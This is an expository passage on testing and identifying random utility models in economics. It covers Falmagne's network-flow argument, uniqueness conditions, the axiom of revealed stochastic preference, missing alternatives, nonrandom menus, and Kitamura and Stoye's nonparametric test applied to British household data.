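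2. If no arrow carries a negative amount, the flow can be split into paths. Start at the full menu and keep following arrows with a positive flow until reaching the empty set, which is always possible because whatever enters a menu also leaves it. Find the smallest amount on this path, give the corresponding ranking that probability, and subtract the amount from every arrow on the path. Inflow still equals outflow everywhere, and at least one more arrow is now empty. Repeat until nothing is left.

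These probabilities add up to one. The rankings whose paths use the arrow for x out of A have a total probability of q(x, A), so by the equation for P(x, A) the distribution reproduces the observed frequencies. In the example with three alternatives and pairs at 2/3, the arrow from {b, c} that removes c is empty, so the one third of the flow that enters {b, c} must continue to {c}, along the path of abc. The other two thirds follow the paths of bca and cab.

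### Different populations with the same frequencies

With four or more alternatives, the result can depend on which path one removes first. In 1998 Peter Fishburn gave an example with two populations. In the first, half the people rank the alternatives abcd and half rank them badc. In the second, half rank them abdc and half rank them bacd. In both populations, people split evenly between a and b whenever both are on the menu. If only one of the two is on the menu, everyone chooses it. From {c, d}, half choose c and half choose d. The two populations therefore choose with the same frequencies from all eleven menus, although they have no ranking in common.

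In the network, the whole flow passes through {c, d}. Half arrives from {b, c, d} and half from {a, c, d}. Half then leaves by removing c and half by removing d. The frequencies do not show how the arriving halves match up with the departing halves. They therefore show how many people prefer a to b and how many prefer c to d, but not whether these are the same people.

Counting the unknowns also explains why the problem begins with four alternatives. Three alternatives have six rankings, whose probabilities add up to one, so there are five unknowns. The three pairs and the full menu give five independent frequencies. With four alternatives there are 23 unknowns but only 17 independent frequencies.

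In the deterministic theory, complete observation usually identifies the preference. Choices from every pair reveal a person's whole ranking, and under Mas-Colell's conditions only one preference fits a whole demand function. *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) contrasts these results with the random utility model, where Falmagne's theorem guarantees that some distribution over preferences exists, but even exact frequencies from every menu may fit many such distributions.

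This matters when a policy affects people with a particular ranking. *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) gives an example in which voters choose among four transport policies: high-speed rail (a), buses and subways (b), congestion pricing (c), and bike lanes with pedestrian zones (d). Suppose the rankings abcd, badc, abdc and bacd have shares of 1/4, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/8, and that the voters with ranking abdc are suburban commuters. An economist who sees only the vote shares for every menu knows that 5/8 of voters prefer a to b and that 5/8 prefer d to c. Suburban commuters are the voters with both preferences. Their share is at most 5/8, when the two groups coincide, and at least 5/8 + 5/8 − 1 = 1/4, when the groups overlap as little as possible. Every share in between is compatible with the votes, so the identified set runs from 1/4 to 5/8.

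### When only one distribution fits

Turansick shows that a distribution over rankings is the only one that fits its choice frequencies if and only if it does not give positive probability to two rankings that, for some k, have the same top k alternatives in different orders and also order the remaining alternatives differently. The rankings abcd and badc are such a pair, with k = 2. A mixture of abcd and bacd is unique, because both rank c above d. With three alternatives no such pair exists, since the top group and the rest must each contain at least two alternatives. Block and Marschak had already shown that the distribution is always unique in that case.

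In the network, the condition rules out two paths that enter a shared menu from different menus, possibly continue together for a while, and then separate. It applies only to paths with positive flow on every arrow. An economist can therefore check uniqueness from the frequencies without first finding a distribution.

Whether the distribution over rankings is unique depends only on which rankings have positive probability. If every ranking does and there are at least four alternatives, the distribution is never unique. This applies to Duncan Luce's widely used model, in which each alternative has a positive weight and is chosen with probability equal to its share of the menu's total weight. Turansick also proves that the economist can determine which rankings occur in the population only if the whole distribution is unique.

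When several distributions over rankings fit, Caradonna and Turansick show that a finite sequence of swaps leads from any one of them to any other. A swap takes two rankings with the same set of top k alternatives and moves equal probability from both to the two rankings formed by exchanging their lower parts. This changes no choice frequency. Sometimes more than one swap is needed. For example, an equal mixture of abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe has the same frequencies as an equal mixture of abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef, but it takes two swaps to turn the first into the second. Since the swaps do not depend on the data, an economist who has found one distribution can use linear programming to calculate the smallest and largest possible share of any group.

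### Restricting the possible rankings

Economists can also obtain a unique distribution by assuming that some rankings never occur. Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, calculate the maximum number of rankings that such an assumption can allow while guaranteeing uniqueness for all data. For n alternatives, it is (n − 2)·2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2, which is 18 of the 24 rankings for four alternatives, 50 of 120 for five, and 1,794 of 362,880 for nine. Some smaller sets, such as Fishburn's four rankings, do not guarantee uniqueness. Uniqueness is guaranteed for the cycle in the example with three alternatives (abc, bca and cab) and for its extension to any number of alternatives.

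Jose Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Jay Lu proposed another restriction in 2017. The economist first puts the alternatives in a fixed order, for example by price. The rankings in the population must then form a sequence in which, once a ranking places the earlier of two alternatives above the later one, all subsequent rankings do too. At most one distribution of this kind fits any given frequencies, but which one depends on the order the economist starts with. Turansick shows that for Fishburn's frequencies, the order a, b, c, d gives the mixture of abcd and badc, whereas a, b, d, c gives the mixture of abdc and bacd. The frequencies alone therefore cannot determine which order is appropriate.

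For choices between lotteries, expected utility theory provides a restriction with more independent support. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that at most one distribution over expected utility preferences fits the choice frequencies. Under expected utility, someone's choices between one lottery and others close to it determine all their choices between lotteries, so the frequencies of these choices are enough to recover the joint distribution of the utilities of all the prizes. Lin shows that the distribution is still unique if people may also be averse to disappointment, as in a 1991 model by Gul. Uniqueness can fail under another small departure from expected utility, *weighted expected utility*, in which each prize has a weight that makes its probability count for more or less. In that model, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not always with four or more.

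## What if some menus or alternatives are never observed?

Falmagne's test needs a lot of data because each Block-Marschak polynomial combines choice frequencies from every menu that contains a given set of alternatives. If any of those menus is never observed, the polynomial can't be calculated. McFadden and Richter's condition works for any collection of menus.

### The axiom of revealed stochastic preference

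A *trial* is a menu together with one or more of its alternatives. Its frequency is the share of people who choose one of those alternatives from the menu. A ranking succeeds in the trial if its highest-ranked alternative in the menu is one of those alternatives. The *Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference* requires that the frequencies in any finite list of trials, repeats allowed, sum to at most the largest number of trials in the list in which a single ranking succeeds.

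For example, the axiom fails if people choose a over b, b over c, and c over a with probability 0.7 each, because these probabilities add up to 2.1 and no ranking agrees with more than two of the three choices.

Random utility implies the axiom because the frequency of a trial is then the probability that a randomly drawn ranking succeeds in it. The sum of the frequencies is therefore the average number of successes, which can't exceed the maximum.

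*Introductory notes on stochastic rationality* (Border 2007) shows how the axiom relates to the strong axiom (SARP). Suppose someone always chooses x¹ when x² is available, x² when x³ is available, and so on up to xⁿ, which they always choose when x¹ is available. All n trials have a frequency of 1, so the frequencies sum to n. A ranking that succeeded in all n trials would contain a cycle, so the maximum is n − 1 and the choices violate the axiom. The axiom therefore rules out the same cycles as SARP when choices never vary, and limits how frequent the choices that form a cycle can be when they do.

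### Why the axiom is sufficient

Stoye proves that the axiom also implies random utility by treating the frequencies as a point in space, with one coordinate for each alternative in each observed menu. Each ranking is also a point, with a 1 for the top-ranked alternative in each menu and a 0 for the others. A random utility model is a weighted average of these points, so some model fits the frequencies if and only if their point lies in the *convex hull* of these points, the set of all such averages.

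If the observed point lies outside the convex hull, a plane separates the two. We can therefore choose a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum of the observed frequencies is greater than the weighted sum for any ranking. Three adjustments turn these weights into a list of trials that violates the axiom.

1. Some weights may be negative. Adding the same number to all of them makes them nonnegative. With J menus, the coordinates of every point add up to J, so this raises all the weighted sums equally.
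2. Some weights may be irrational. There are finitely many rankings and the inequalities are strict, so replacing the weights with rational numbers close enough to them doesn't reverse any inequality.
3. Multiplying the weights by a common denominator makes them whole numbers. A weight of 3 then means that the trial appears on the list three times.

If the axiom holds, there is no such list, so the point must lie inside the convex hull.

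The axiom covers infinitely many lists because trials can repeat, but only finitely many need checking, one for each flat face of the convex hull. Kono and colleagues show that if the economist knows the frequencies from every menu, it is enough to check lists in which each choice from a menu appears at most twice. If some alternatives' frequencies are missing, the economist may also need to check lists with more repetitions.

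Economists can avoid the lists by solving a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities of the rankings, which must be nonnegative and add up to 1. For each alternative in each observed menu, the probabilities of the rankings that place it first in that menu must add up to its observed choice frequency. Border minimizes the total frequency that the rankings leave unexplained, and the minimum is zero exactly when a random utility model fits. Otherwise, the solution of the dual program provides weights that violate the axiom. Afriat's theorem has the same structure, since either the Afriat inequalities have a solution or the purchases contain a forbidden cycle. The drawback of the linear program is that it has one unknown per ranking, or 3,628,800 for ten alternatives.

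### When people choose only from pairs

Many experiments on whether preferences are transitive offer only two alternatives at a time. Let P(x, y) be the share of people who choose x from the pair {x, y}. For any three alternatives, the axiom implies the *triangle inequalities*,

1 ≤ P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2.

The lower limit follows from applying the upper limit to the reverse cycle. If all three shares equal α, the inequalities require α to lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Border shows that every such α is possible by giving the rankings abc, bca and cab a probability of α − 1/3 each, and the other three rankings 2/3 − α each.

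With up to five alternatives, pairwise frequencies fit a random utility model if and only if all the triangle inequalities hold, as Hess, Daly and Batley (2018) report in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*. With six, frequencies can satisfy all these inequalities and still not fit a random utility model. For example, suppose the alternatives are a, b, c, a′, b′ and c′. Everyone chooses both b′ and c′ over a, both a′ and c′ over b, and both a′ and b′ over c. People split evenly on every other pair, including a and a′, b and b′, and c and c′.

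All the triangle inequalities hold in this example. Half the people rank a above a′, half rank b above b′, and half rank c above c′. These shares add up to 1.5, so some people must have at least two of these rankings, say a above a′ and b above b′. If they rank a above b, they also rank a above b′, and if they rank b above a, they also rank b above a′. But nobody ranks a above b′ or b above a′, so no random utility model fits.

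The general condition that fails here is the *fence inequality*. Doignon, Fiorini and Joret (2005) report in *Facets of the linear ordering polytope* that researchers in mathematical psychology and operations research discovered it independently, and that some had previously thought the simplest inequalities were the only ones. Others have since found many more inequalities.

Nobody has a complete list of the inequalities for more than seven alternatives. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, report that the list for eight alternatives contains at least 488,602,996 inequalities, although there are only 40,320 rankings. A manageable list for every number of alternatives is unlikely to exist, because for pairs, finding the ranking that matches the choice in the most trials is the *linear ordering problem*, which is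 NP-hard.

With complete data, by contrast, Falmagne's test for eight alternatives needs only 1,024 polynomials, so frequencies from larger menus make the test much simpler. Davis-Stober and colleagues adapt the network-flow argument to missing frequencies. They treat the flow on each arrow as unknown instead of calculating it, and use linear programming to look for nonnegative flows that reproduce the pairwise frequencies. With eight alternatives, the network of menus has 1,024 unknown flows. They also construct networks for preferences that allow ties or ignore small differences.

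### When some alternatives' frequencies are always missing

Sometimes the economist observes the menus but not all the choices from them. In an example by Kono and colleagues, people commute by bus, by train, on foot or by car. The bus and train companies' revenues show how many people use each, but nobody counts those who walk or drive. If only one of the two uncounted options is available, its share is one minus the bus and train shares. If both are available, the economist knows only their combined share.

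The polynomials for the bus and the train can still be calculated and must be nonnegative, but this is no longer sufficient, as the following frequencies show.

| Menu | Bus | Train | Walking and driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four options | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Bus, train and walking | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Bus, train and driving | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Bus, walking and driving | 10% | – | 90% |
| Train, walking and driving | – | 10% | 90% |
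| Bus and train | 50% | 50% | – |
| Bus and either walking or driving | 40% | – | 60% |
| Train and either walking or driving | – | 40% | 60% |

All the polynomials for the bus and the train are nonnegative, but no random utility model fits the data. When people can only take the bus or walk, 40% take the bus. When the train is also available, 40% take the bus or the train. In a random utility model, the people who prefer the bus or the train to walking must then be exactly those who prefer the bus to walking. The same holds for driving. The people who prefer the bus or the train to both walking and driving must therefore be those who prefer the bus to both, so the two groups should be the same size. Yet 20% choose the bus or the train from all four options, and only 10% choose the bus when the train is missing.

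The network of menus leads to a general condition. For example, three menus contain the bus and at least one of walking and driving, but not the train. Flow can enter this group only through arrows that remove the train, because removing walking or driving from a menu outside the group never leads into it. So the flow that leaves through arrows that remove the bus can't exceed the flow that enters. Here 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 enters and 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 leaves through those arrows, which violates the condition.

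Kono and colleagues prove that a random utility model fits if and only if the polynomials are nonnegative and a balance condition of this kind holds for each of a finite number of groups of menus. The transport example has eight groups. The theorem requires that if the economist observes a menu, they also observe every larger one. None of the conditions is redundant, which is unusual for incomplete data.

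### Pooling the missing alternatives

Economists who estimate demand usually pool everything they don't observe into a single alternative, the *outside option*. In the transport example, this means treating walking and driving as one alternative and using only the menus that contain both or neither. The choice frequencies from those menus fit a random utility model. In one such model, 40% of people rank the outside option first, then the bus, then the train, and another 40% rank it first, then the train, then the bus. A further 10% rank the bus first and the train last, and the remaining 10% rank the train first and the bus last. The contradiction disappears because it involves menus with only one of the two missing alternatives, which pooling leaves out. The August 2026 version of *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* warns that pooling can lead to incorrect conclusions in this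 way.

Pooling also makes it harder to estimate the missing frequencies. A government that is considering a petrol tax may want to know how many people drive. Suppose that 60% of people walk or drive when all four options are available, 30% walk when driving is impossible, and 50% drive when walking is impossible. Based on the pooled 60% alone, the share of drivers could be anything from 0 to 60%. Under random utility, adding walking to the menu can't increase the share of drivers, so at most 50% drive. Adding driving can't increase the share of walkers, so at most 30% walk and at least 30% drive. The economist can't narrow the range of 30% to 50% any further, because people whose top two options are walking and driving could rank them in either order without changing any observed frequency.

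With more alternatives, finding these bounds is a standard network-flow problem, which fast algorithms can solve. Kono and colleagues tested the method on McCausland and co-authors' experiment, in which 141 people chose six times from every menu that can be formed from five lotteries. The data did not quite fit random utility, so they first replaced the observed frequencies with the closest ones from a standard parametric model. They then hid the frequencies of two lotteries and used the method to bound one of them. The bounds were much narrower than with pooling, especially for large menus, but some of the true frequencies were slightly outside them.

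### When the outside option varies between menus

Kono and colleagues assume that the outside option always contains the same alternatives. Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, drop this assumption. In a study of breakfast cereals, for example, the outside option may include pancakes in one shop and both pancakes and omelettes in another, and the economist doesn't know which shop offers what. They still assume that the distribution of preferences is the same for every menu and doesn't depend on what the outside option contains.

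If the outside option can contain enough different alternatives, only two restrictions remain:

- Adding the outside option to a menu never increases the share of a listed product.
- The frequencies from menus without the outside option fit a random utility model.

However, adding a listed product can now increase the share of the outside option. Suppose 40% of people like pancakes best, 40% like brand A best, and 20% like omelettes best and brand A second. In a shop that sells only brand A, the outside option consists of pancakes and gets 40%. A shop that also sells the expensive brand B is in a richer area where omelettes are available too, so the outside option gets 60%. This increase violates regularity, so a model that treats the outside option as a single alternative can't explain it.

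In many markets people can always choose the outside option, so the economist never sees a menu without it. The two restrictions then require only that some random utility model for the listed products give each of them at least its observed share in every menu. With 20 brands, the data can't refute the theory if no brand ever gets more than 5%, because if all rankings of the brands were equally likely, each brand would get at least 5% in every menu that includes it.

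The usual model with a single outside option is valid if no consumer ranks a listed product between two alternatives in the outside option, or if the distribution of the outside option's contents is the same for every menu. Economists should therefore group only close substitutes whose availability doesn't vary systematically between markets. In simulations, Liao and colleagues found that the usual model can be badly biased when neither condition holds, sometimes enough to reverse the estimated ranking of two products.

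### When menus are not assigned at random

All the tests so far assume that the people who face one menu have the same distribution of preferences as those who face another. Experimenters can ensure this by assigning menus at random, but online platforms often choose what to show each customer. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, studies what happens without this assumption.

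In Wang's example, a delivery platform offers a sushi restaurant (a) and a pizzeria (b), and then adds an expensive sushi restaurant (c) that nobody orders from. Half the customers rank the restaurants abc, and the other half bac. The platform shows c to 90% of the sushi lovers but only 10% of the pizza lovers. Among customers who see only a and b, 10% choose a. Among those who see all three, 90% do. Adding c seems to make a more attractive, which would violate regularity, but every customer has a stable preference.

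Without random assignment of menus, random utility has no empirical content. The economist can explain any choice frequencies by assuming that each person ranks the alternative they chose above all others, and that the platform happened to show each menu to people whose preferences produce those frequencies.

Economists can still bound how many people in the whole population would choose an alternative a from a menu A, provided they also know how many people saw each menu. At least as many people would choose a from A as chose a from menus that contain everything in A. The upper bound is everyone except those who chose another alternative in A when a was available, since they would not choose a from A. Wang proves that these bounds can't be improved without further assumptions.

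In the example, half the customers see each menu. Of all customers, 5% choose a and 45% choose b from {a, b}, while 45% choose a and 5% choose b from {a, b, c}. Everyone could choose either a or b, and 50% chose a, so exactly 50% of the population would choose a from {a, b}. From {a, b, c}, at least 45% would choose a, because that many did, and at most 50% would, because the other 50% chose b when a was available. The new restaurant therefore can't have made the old one more attractive.

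Exact answers require an assumption about how the platform assigns menus. Wang assumes that the probability of showing someone a menu depends only on what they would choose from it, and that this rule is the same in several markets. For the menu {a, b}, let g be the probability of showing it to someone who would choose a, and h the probability for someone who would choose b. In the market above, 5% of customers saw this menu and chose a, so 0.05/g of the population would choose a from it. Similarly, 0.45/h would choose b. These shares must add up to 1:

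0.05/g + 0.45/h = 1.

Suppose that in another market, 8% of customers saw the menu and chose a, and 18% saw it and chose b. This gives 0.08/g + 0.18/h = 1. The only solution to both equations is g = 0.1 and h = 0.9, so the share that would choose a is 50% in the first market and 80% in the second. In general, the economist needs at least as many markets as alternatives in the menu, and preferences must differ enough across markets.

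Under these assumptions the theory is testable again. The calculated probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, each person's probabilities of seeing the different menus must add up to 1, and the shares in each market must satisfy the axiom of revealed stochastic preference. If any of these conditions fails, random utility or the assumptions about how the platform assigns menus must be wrong, but the economist cannot tell which.

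## What can be tested when each consumer is seen only once?

From a repeated cross-section, such as an annual survey of different households, economists can estimate how purchases were distributed across the population at each year's prices, but they can't check WARP or GARP for any one household. They can estimate bounds on the share of people who violate WARP. If they assume that the distribution of preferences is the same every year and does not depend on the budget, they can test the random utility model.

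### How many people violate WARP?

Suppose everyone has 4 to spend, and prices are (2, 1) in 2024 and (1, 2) in 2025. Ignoring the one bundle that costs 4 in both years, a person violates WARP if each of their two purchases would have cost less than 4 in the other year, because each is then revealed preferred to the other.

In 2024, 70% of the people in the survey buy a bundle that would have cost less in 2025. In 2025, 50% of a new sample buy a bundle that would have cost less in 2024. Since 70% and 50% add up to 120%, at least 20% of the population must belong to both groups and violate WARP. At most 50% can, because the smaller group is 50% of the population. Every share in between is compatible with the data. In general, if the shares are a and b, the share of violators is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b.

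In *Revealed Preferences in a Heterogeneous Population*, Hoderlein and Stoye (2014) show that, with two goods, these bounds correspond to intuitive assumptions about behaviour. In the example, suppose that ranking people by how much of good 1 they buy gives the same order in 2024 and 2025. The 70% who buy the most in 2024 then overlap as little as possible with the 50% who buy the least in 2025, so 20% violate WARP. If the ranking is completely reversed, 50% violate WARP. If each person's two purchases are statistically independent, the share is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. With more than two goods, these simple links disappear, and an assumption that sounds reasonable can lead to surprising conclusions.

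Hoderlein and Stoye applied the bounds to the British Family Expenditure Survey. The upper bounds were often positive, but the lower bounds were not significantly above zero. The data are therefore compatible with a population in which nobody violates WARP, but often also with one in which some people do.

### Inconsistent people in a consistent population

With two budgets, a random utility model fits the two shares if and only if the lower bound is zero, that is, when a + b is at most 1. The shares of 70% and 50% fail this test. If both shares are 50%, they pass, although up to half of the population might violate WARP.

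Im and Rehbeck (2022), in *Non-rationalizable individuals and stochastic rationalizability*, show that a population passes if and only if violators do not outnumber the people whose two purchases would both have cost *more* in the other year. It therefore always fails if more than half the people are violators.

Suppose that 10% of people violate WARP and that, for the other 90%, each year's purchase would have cost more in the other year. The economist sees that 10% of purchases in each year would have cost less in the other year, and the population passes. In the random utility model that fits these shares, only the 2024 purchase would have cost less in the other year for 10% of people, only the 2025 purchase for another 10%, and neither purchase for the remaining 80%, so nobody violates WARP. The first two groups do not exist in the actual population. Im and Rehbeck warn that estimates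 of who gains or loses from a price change can be wrong for this reason.

A population that chooses at random can also pass the test. If everyone picks a random point on their budget line, one third of the purchases in each year would have cost less in the other year. The two shares add up to 2/3, so the population passes, although one person in nine violates WARP. A larger sample would not reveal these violations, because the population itself satisfies the condition.

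Conversely, a population can fail the test even when nearly everyone in it is consistent. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives an example in which the two shares are 100% and 10%. They add up to 110%, so random utility fails. But the lower and upper bounds on the share of people who violate WARP are both 10%, so exactly 90% satisfy it. The paper concludes that some populations that fail the test may contain more consistent people than some that pass.

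Similar caution applies when the probabilities describe one person's repeated choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, imagine a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to act as a committed Republican or a committed socialist. A random utility model with two preferences fits this behaviour, but most people would not call it rational.

### Patches and types

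Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, developed a test for any finite number of budgets and any number of goods. The test builds on McFadden and Richter's result for finite menus. A budget contains infinitely many bundles, so Kitamura and Stoye first make the problem finite.

1. They cut each budget into *patches*. Two bundles on the same budget belong to the same patch if every other budget either contains both of them or contains neither. All purchases on a patch therefore reveal the same comparisons, and random utility doesn't restrict how purchases are spread within it.
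2. They list every combination of one patch from each budget, and keep those that satisfy SARP. These are the *rational types*.
3. They write each rational type as a column of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every patch it chooses. Random utility fits if and only if some nonnegative weights on the columns reproduce the observed share of every patch.

In the two-year example, each budget has two patches, so there are four combinations, and SARP excludes one. The remaining three give the following matrix.

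| Patch | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 purchase, cheaper in 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 purchase, dearer in 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 purchase, cheaper in 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 purchase, dearer in 2024 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To match the shares a and b, type A needs a weight of a, type B a weight of b, and type C the remainder, 1 − a − b. This remainder is nonnegative exactly when a + b is at most 1.

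### Why pairs of budgets are not enough

With three goods, choice data can be consistent with random utility on every pair of budgets but not on all the budgets together. For example, suppose everyone has 4 to spend at each of three price lists, which are proportional to those in one of Kitamura and Stoye's examples.

| Prices | Bought by 70% | Bought by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 2) |
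| (1, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| (1, 1, 2) | (0, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 0) |

Each bundle in the middle column would have cost only 3 at the prices in the next row (the top row, for the bottom bundle) and 5 at the remaining prices. Each bundle in the last column would have cost 6 at either of the other price lists. No two purchases contradict each other, so nobody violates WARP. But anyone who buys all three middle bundles violates SARP, because each purchase is revealed preferred to the one in the row above, and the top one to the bottom one. A consistent person can buy at most two of these bundles. Since their three shares add up to 210%, at least 10% of people must violate SARP, and no random utility model fits.

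With two goods, checking every pair of budgets is enough, as *A dual approach to nonparametric characterization for random utility models* (2024) notes. If consumers are ranked by their purchases of good 1 and everyone keeps the same rank on every budget, the number of WARP violations is as low as possible for all pairs of budgets at once. So if every pair passes, this arrangement contains no WARP violations and, because there are only two goods, no SARP violations either. The paper also expresses the general condition as a list of inequalities, so an economist who finds a violation can see which budgets are responsible.

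### Allowing for sampling error

Even if random utility is true, the shares in a sample rarely fit it exactly. Suppose each year's sample contains 1,000 people and the two shares are 52% and 51%. They add up to 103%, so no mixture of rational types reproduces them. The closest mixture gives 50.5% and 49.5%. If the true shares added up to exactly 100%, the sample shares would exceed 100% by 3 points or more about 9% of the time, so the violation is not significant at the 5% level.

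Kitamura and Stoye's test statistic generalizes this calculation. It is the total sample size times the squared distance between the observed shares and the closest mixture. In the example, each of the four observed patch shares differs by 0.015 from its value in the closest mixture, so the statistic is 2,000 × 4 × 0.015² = 1.8.

With many budgets, there is no simple formula for how large the statistic can get by chance. Kitamura and Stoye estimate this with a *bootstrap*. They repeatedly draw new samples from the data, shift the resulting shares so that they are centred on a mixture of rational types, and recalculate the statistic. When the population only just satisfies some of the conditions for random utility, one can't tell from a sample whether those conditions hold with equality or with a little room to spare. Kitamura and Stoye therefore require every rational type to have a small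 minimum weight, which shrinks as the sample grows. In effect, the bootstrap then treats conditions that are close to equality as equalities. Without this adjustment, the test can reject random utility too often.

In simulations with three budgets and 1,000 people per budget, the test rejected each of three inconsistent populations at least 97% of the time. It rejected borderline populations 5% to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With 100 people per budget, the rejection rate for the inconsistent populations fell to between 20% and 93%.

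### Evidence from British households

Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to the Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999, using 26,341 observations of households with a car and at least one child. They grouped purchases into food, other nondurable goods, and services, then split the nondurable goods further for versions with four and five goods.

The theory requires everyone in a given year to have the same budget, but households spend different amounts. Kitamura and Stoye therefore estimated how purchases would be distributed if every household spent that year's median amount. Because tastes may be related to total spending, they used household income to correct the estimates. Deb and colleagues' version of the test for preferences over prices allows for different levels of spending, so it doesn't need this estimation.

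In most blocks of seven or eight consecutive years, the estimated shares did not fit random utility exactly, but the violations were never significant, and the lowest p-value in 75 tests was 0.13. Kitamura and Stoye suggest that the many small violations may come from estimating each year separately. If prices barely change between two years, the relevant pair of shares adds up to just under 100% in the population, and separate estimates can easily push the sum above 100%. In one case, the estimated sum was 100.6%.

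Some of the tests were also undemanding, because budgets tended to grow over time and many didn't cross. For three goods in 1993 to 1999, the seven budgets had only nine patches and three rational types, which is what we would get if just two of the budgets crossed. The test for those years could check only the condition for that one pair.

The same method can test other theories if the economist replaces the list of types. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* requires each type to satisfy only WARP. In the example with three price lists, each budget has four patches, and SARP allows 25 of the 64 combinations while WARP allows 27. Those 27 include the cycle that at least 10% of the population must follow, so the population fits the weaker model. The paper reports evidence from the Family Expenditure Survey against random utility and in favour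 of the weaker model. Kitamura and Stoye found no significant violation of random utility in the same survey, so the evidence on whether British households' preferences are transitive is mixed.

### The computational burden

The number of rational types grows very quickly with the number of budgets. With seven budgets, each can have up to 2⁶ = 64 patches, so there can be about 4.4 trillion combinations. Kitamura and Stoye build the types one budget at a time and abandon a combination as soon as it contains a cycle. The largest matrix in their application had 336,467 types. Listing the types took up to an hour. Calculating one test statistic took about five seconds, and the bootstrap has to repeat that calculation many times.

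Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock (2021), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, prove that calculating the test statistic is NP-hard, but they make the test much faster with *column generation*. The closest mixture usually needs only a few types, so column generation can avoid listing most types.

The procedure starts with a small set of rational types and finds the mixture of them that is closest to the data. Each patch's score is its observed share minus its share in the mixture. The computer then searches for a rational type whose patches have a total score above a certain threshold. Adding such a type brings the mixture closer to the data, and the procedure repeats until no such type exists. The mixture is then the closest one possible.

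Suppose that both shares in the example with two years are 30%, and the procedure starts with types A and B. The closest mixture gives each type a weight of 50%. In each year, its share for the patch that would have cost less in the other year is 20 points too high, and its share for the other patch is 20 points too low. Type C chooses the other patch in both years, so its score is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, above the threshold of 0. Adding type C gives an exact fit, with weights of 30% on A, 30% on B and 40% on C.

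Finding a type with a high score is itself difficult, so Smeulders and colleagues first try a quick approximate method and use an exact one only if that finds nothing. They also stop a bootstrap calculation once it is clear that its result will be below the observed statistic. Smeulders and colleagues show that the minimum weights in the bootstrap can be imposed on a suitable subset of types instead of a complete list, and they use 1,000 types. The table gives their results for three goods in the Family Expenditure Survey.

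| Years in the test | Approximate number of rational types | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 to 18,000 | 7 seconds |
| 10 | 880 to 75 million | 22 seconds |
| 15 | 7 billion to 26 trillion | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²⁰ | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 25 | not reported | 16 hours |

The violations remained insignificant over these longer periods. Computation is still an obstacle for other kinds of data. Ok and Tserenjigmid doubt that the test is feasible for an experiment with 27 alternatives and 79 pairs. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) is an attempt to find better methods.

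### What a panel adds

If economists see the same people at several budgets, they can test each person's purchases directly and count the violators. This test assumes that a person's preferences never change. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) studies a weaker theory, the *dynamic random utility model*. Each person maximizes a utility function in every period, but the function may change over time in any way. The distribution of these sequences of utility functions must not depend on which budgets or menus people face.

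One person's choices can never refute random utility, because a different utility function could explain each choice. A panel can refute it, even if nobody faces two budgets that could reveal a contradiction. Suppose an experimenter randomly gives half the subjects the 2024 budget and the other half the 2025 budget. In each group, 50% buy a bundle that the other group could have bought with money left over. These shares add up to 100%, so random utility fits.

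Later, all subjects choose between tea and coffee. In both groups, those who bought a bundle that would have cost less on the other budget choose tea, and everyone else chooses coffee. Because the groups are random samples of the same population, the first group's choices imply that all tea drinkers would buy such a bundle on the 2024 budget, and the second group's choices imply the same for the 2025 budget. Every tea drinker's preferences would therefore have violated WARP at the time of the first choice. The dynamic model fails, although testing each period separately would reveal no violation.

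Kashaev and colleagues extend the method of Kitamura and Stoye to test the model in general. A dynamic type consists of one rational type for each period, and the data are the frequencies of whole sequences of choices. Three alternatives have six rankings, so there are 36 dynamic types over two periods. The matrix for several periods is the Kronecker product of the matrices for each period, which makes it easier to compute. Kashaev and colleagues also use this structure to derive the model's inequalities from those for a single period.

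Some economists instead pool all the periods of a panel and treat the data as a cross-section. Im and Rehbeck show that if everyone has stable preferences and the same people face every budget, the pooled data always fit random utility. However, people whose choices don't fit stable preferences can go unnoticed, just as in a repeated cross-section. Kashaev and colleagues point out that if preferences change over time, pooling can also make economists wrongly reject the dynamic model.

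The dynamic model was tested on data from an online experiment in which 2,135 people made a series of choices between two lotteries. About 8% of the participants made choices that no fixed utility function could explain. The test did not reject the model, and simulations of the same design suggested that the test had high power. A version of the model that required expected utility in every period did not fit the data.

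## Can rationality be tested when demand distributions are known at every price?

Kitamura and Stoye's test works with a finite number of budgets. If an economist instead knows how demand is distributed across the population at every combination of prices and income, testing rationality is the stochastic counterpart of the integrability problem, which the Hurwicz-Uzawa theorem solves for a single consumer. But the economist still never observes the same person at two budgets, and so can't calculate anyone's Slutsky matrix.

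Economists who study this case again assume that the distribution of preferences doesn't depend on the budget. They also assume that each person's demand is differentiable. They measure prices and income in units of one good, the *numeraire*, whose price is therefore 1. Purchases of the numeraire follow from the budget equation, so the tests concern only the other goods.

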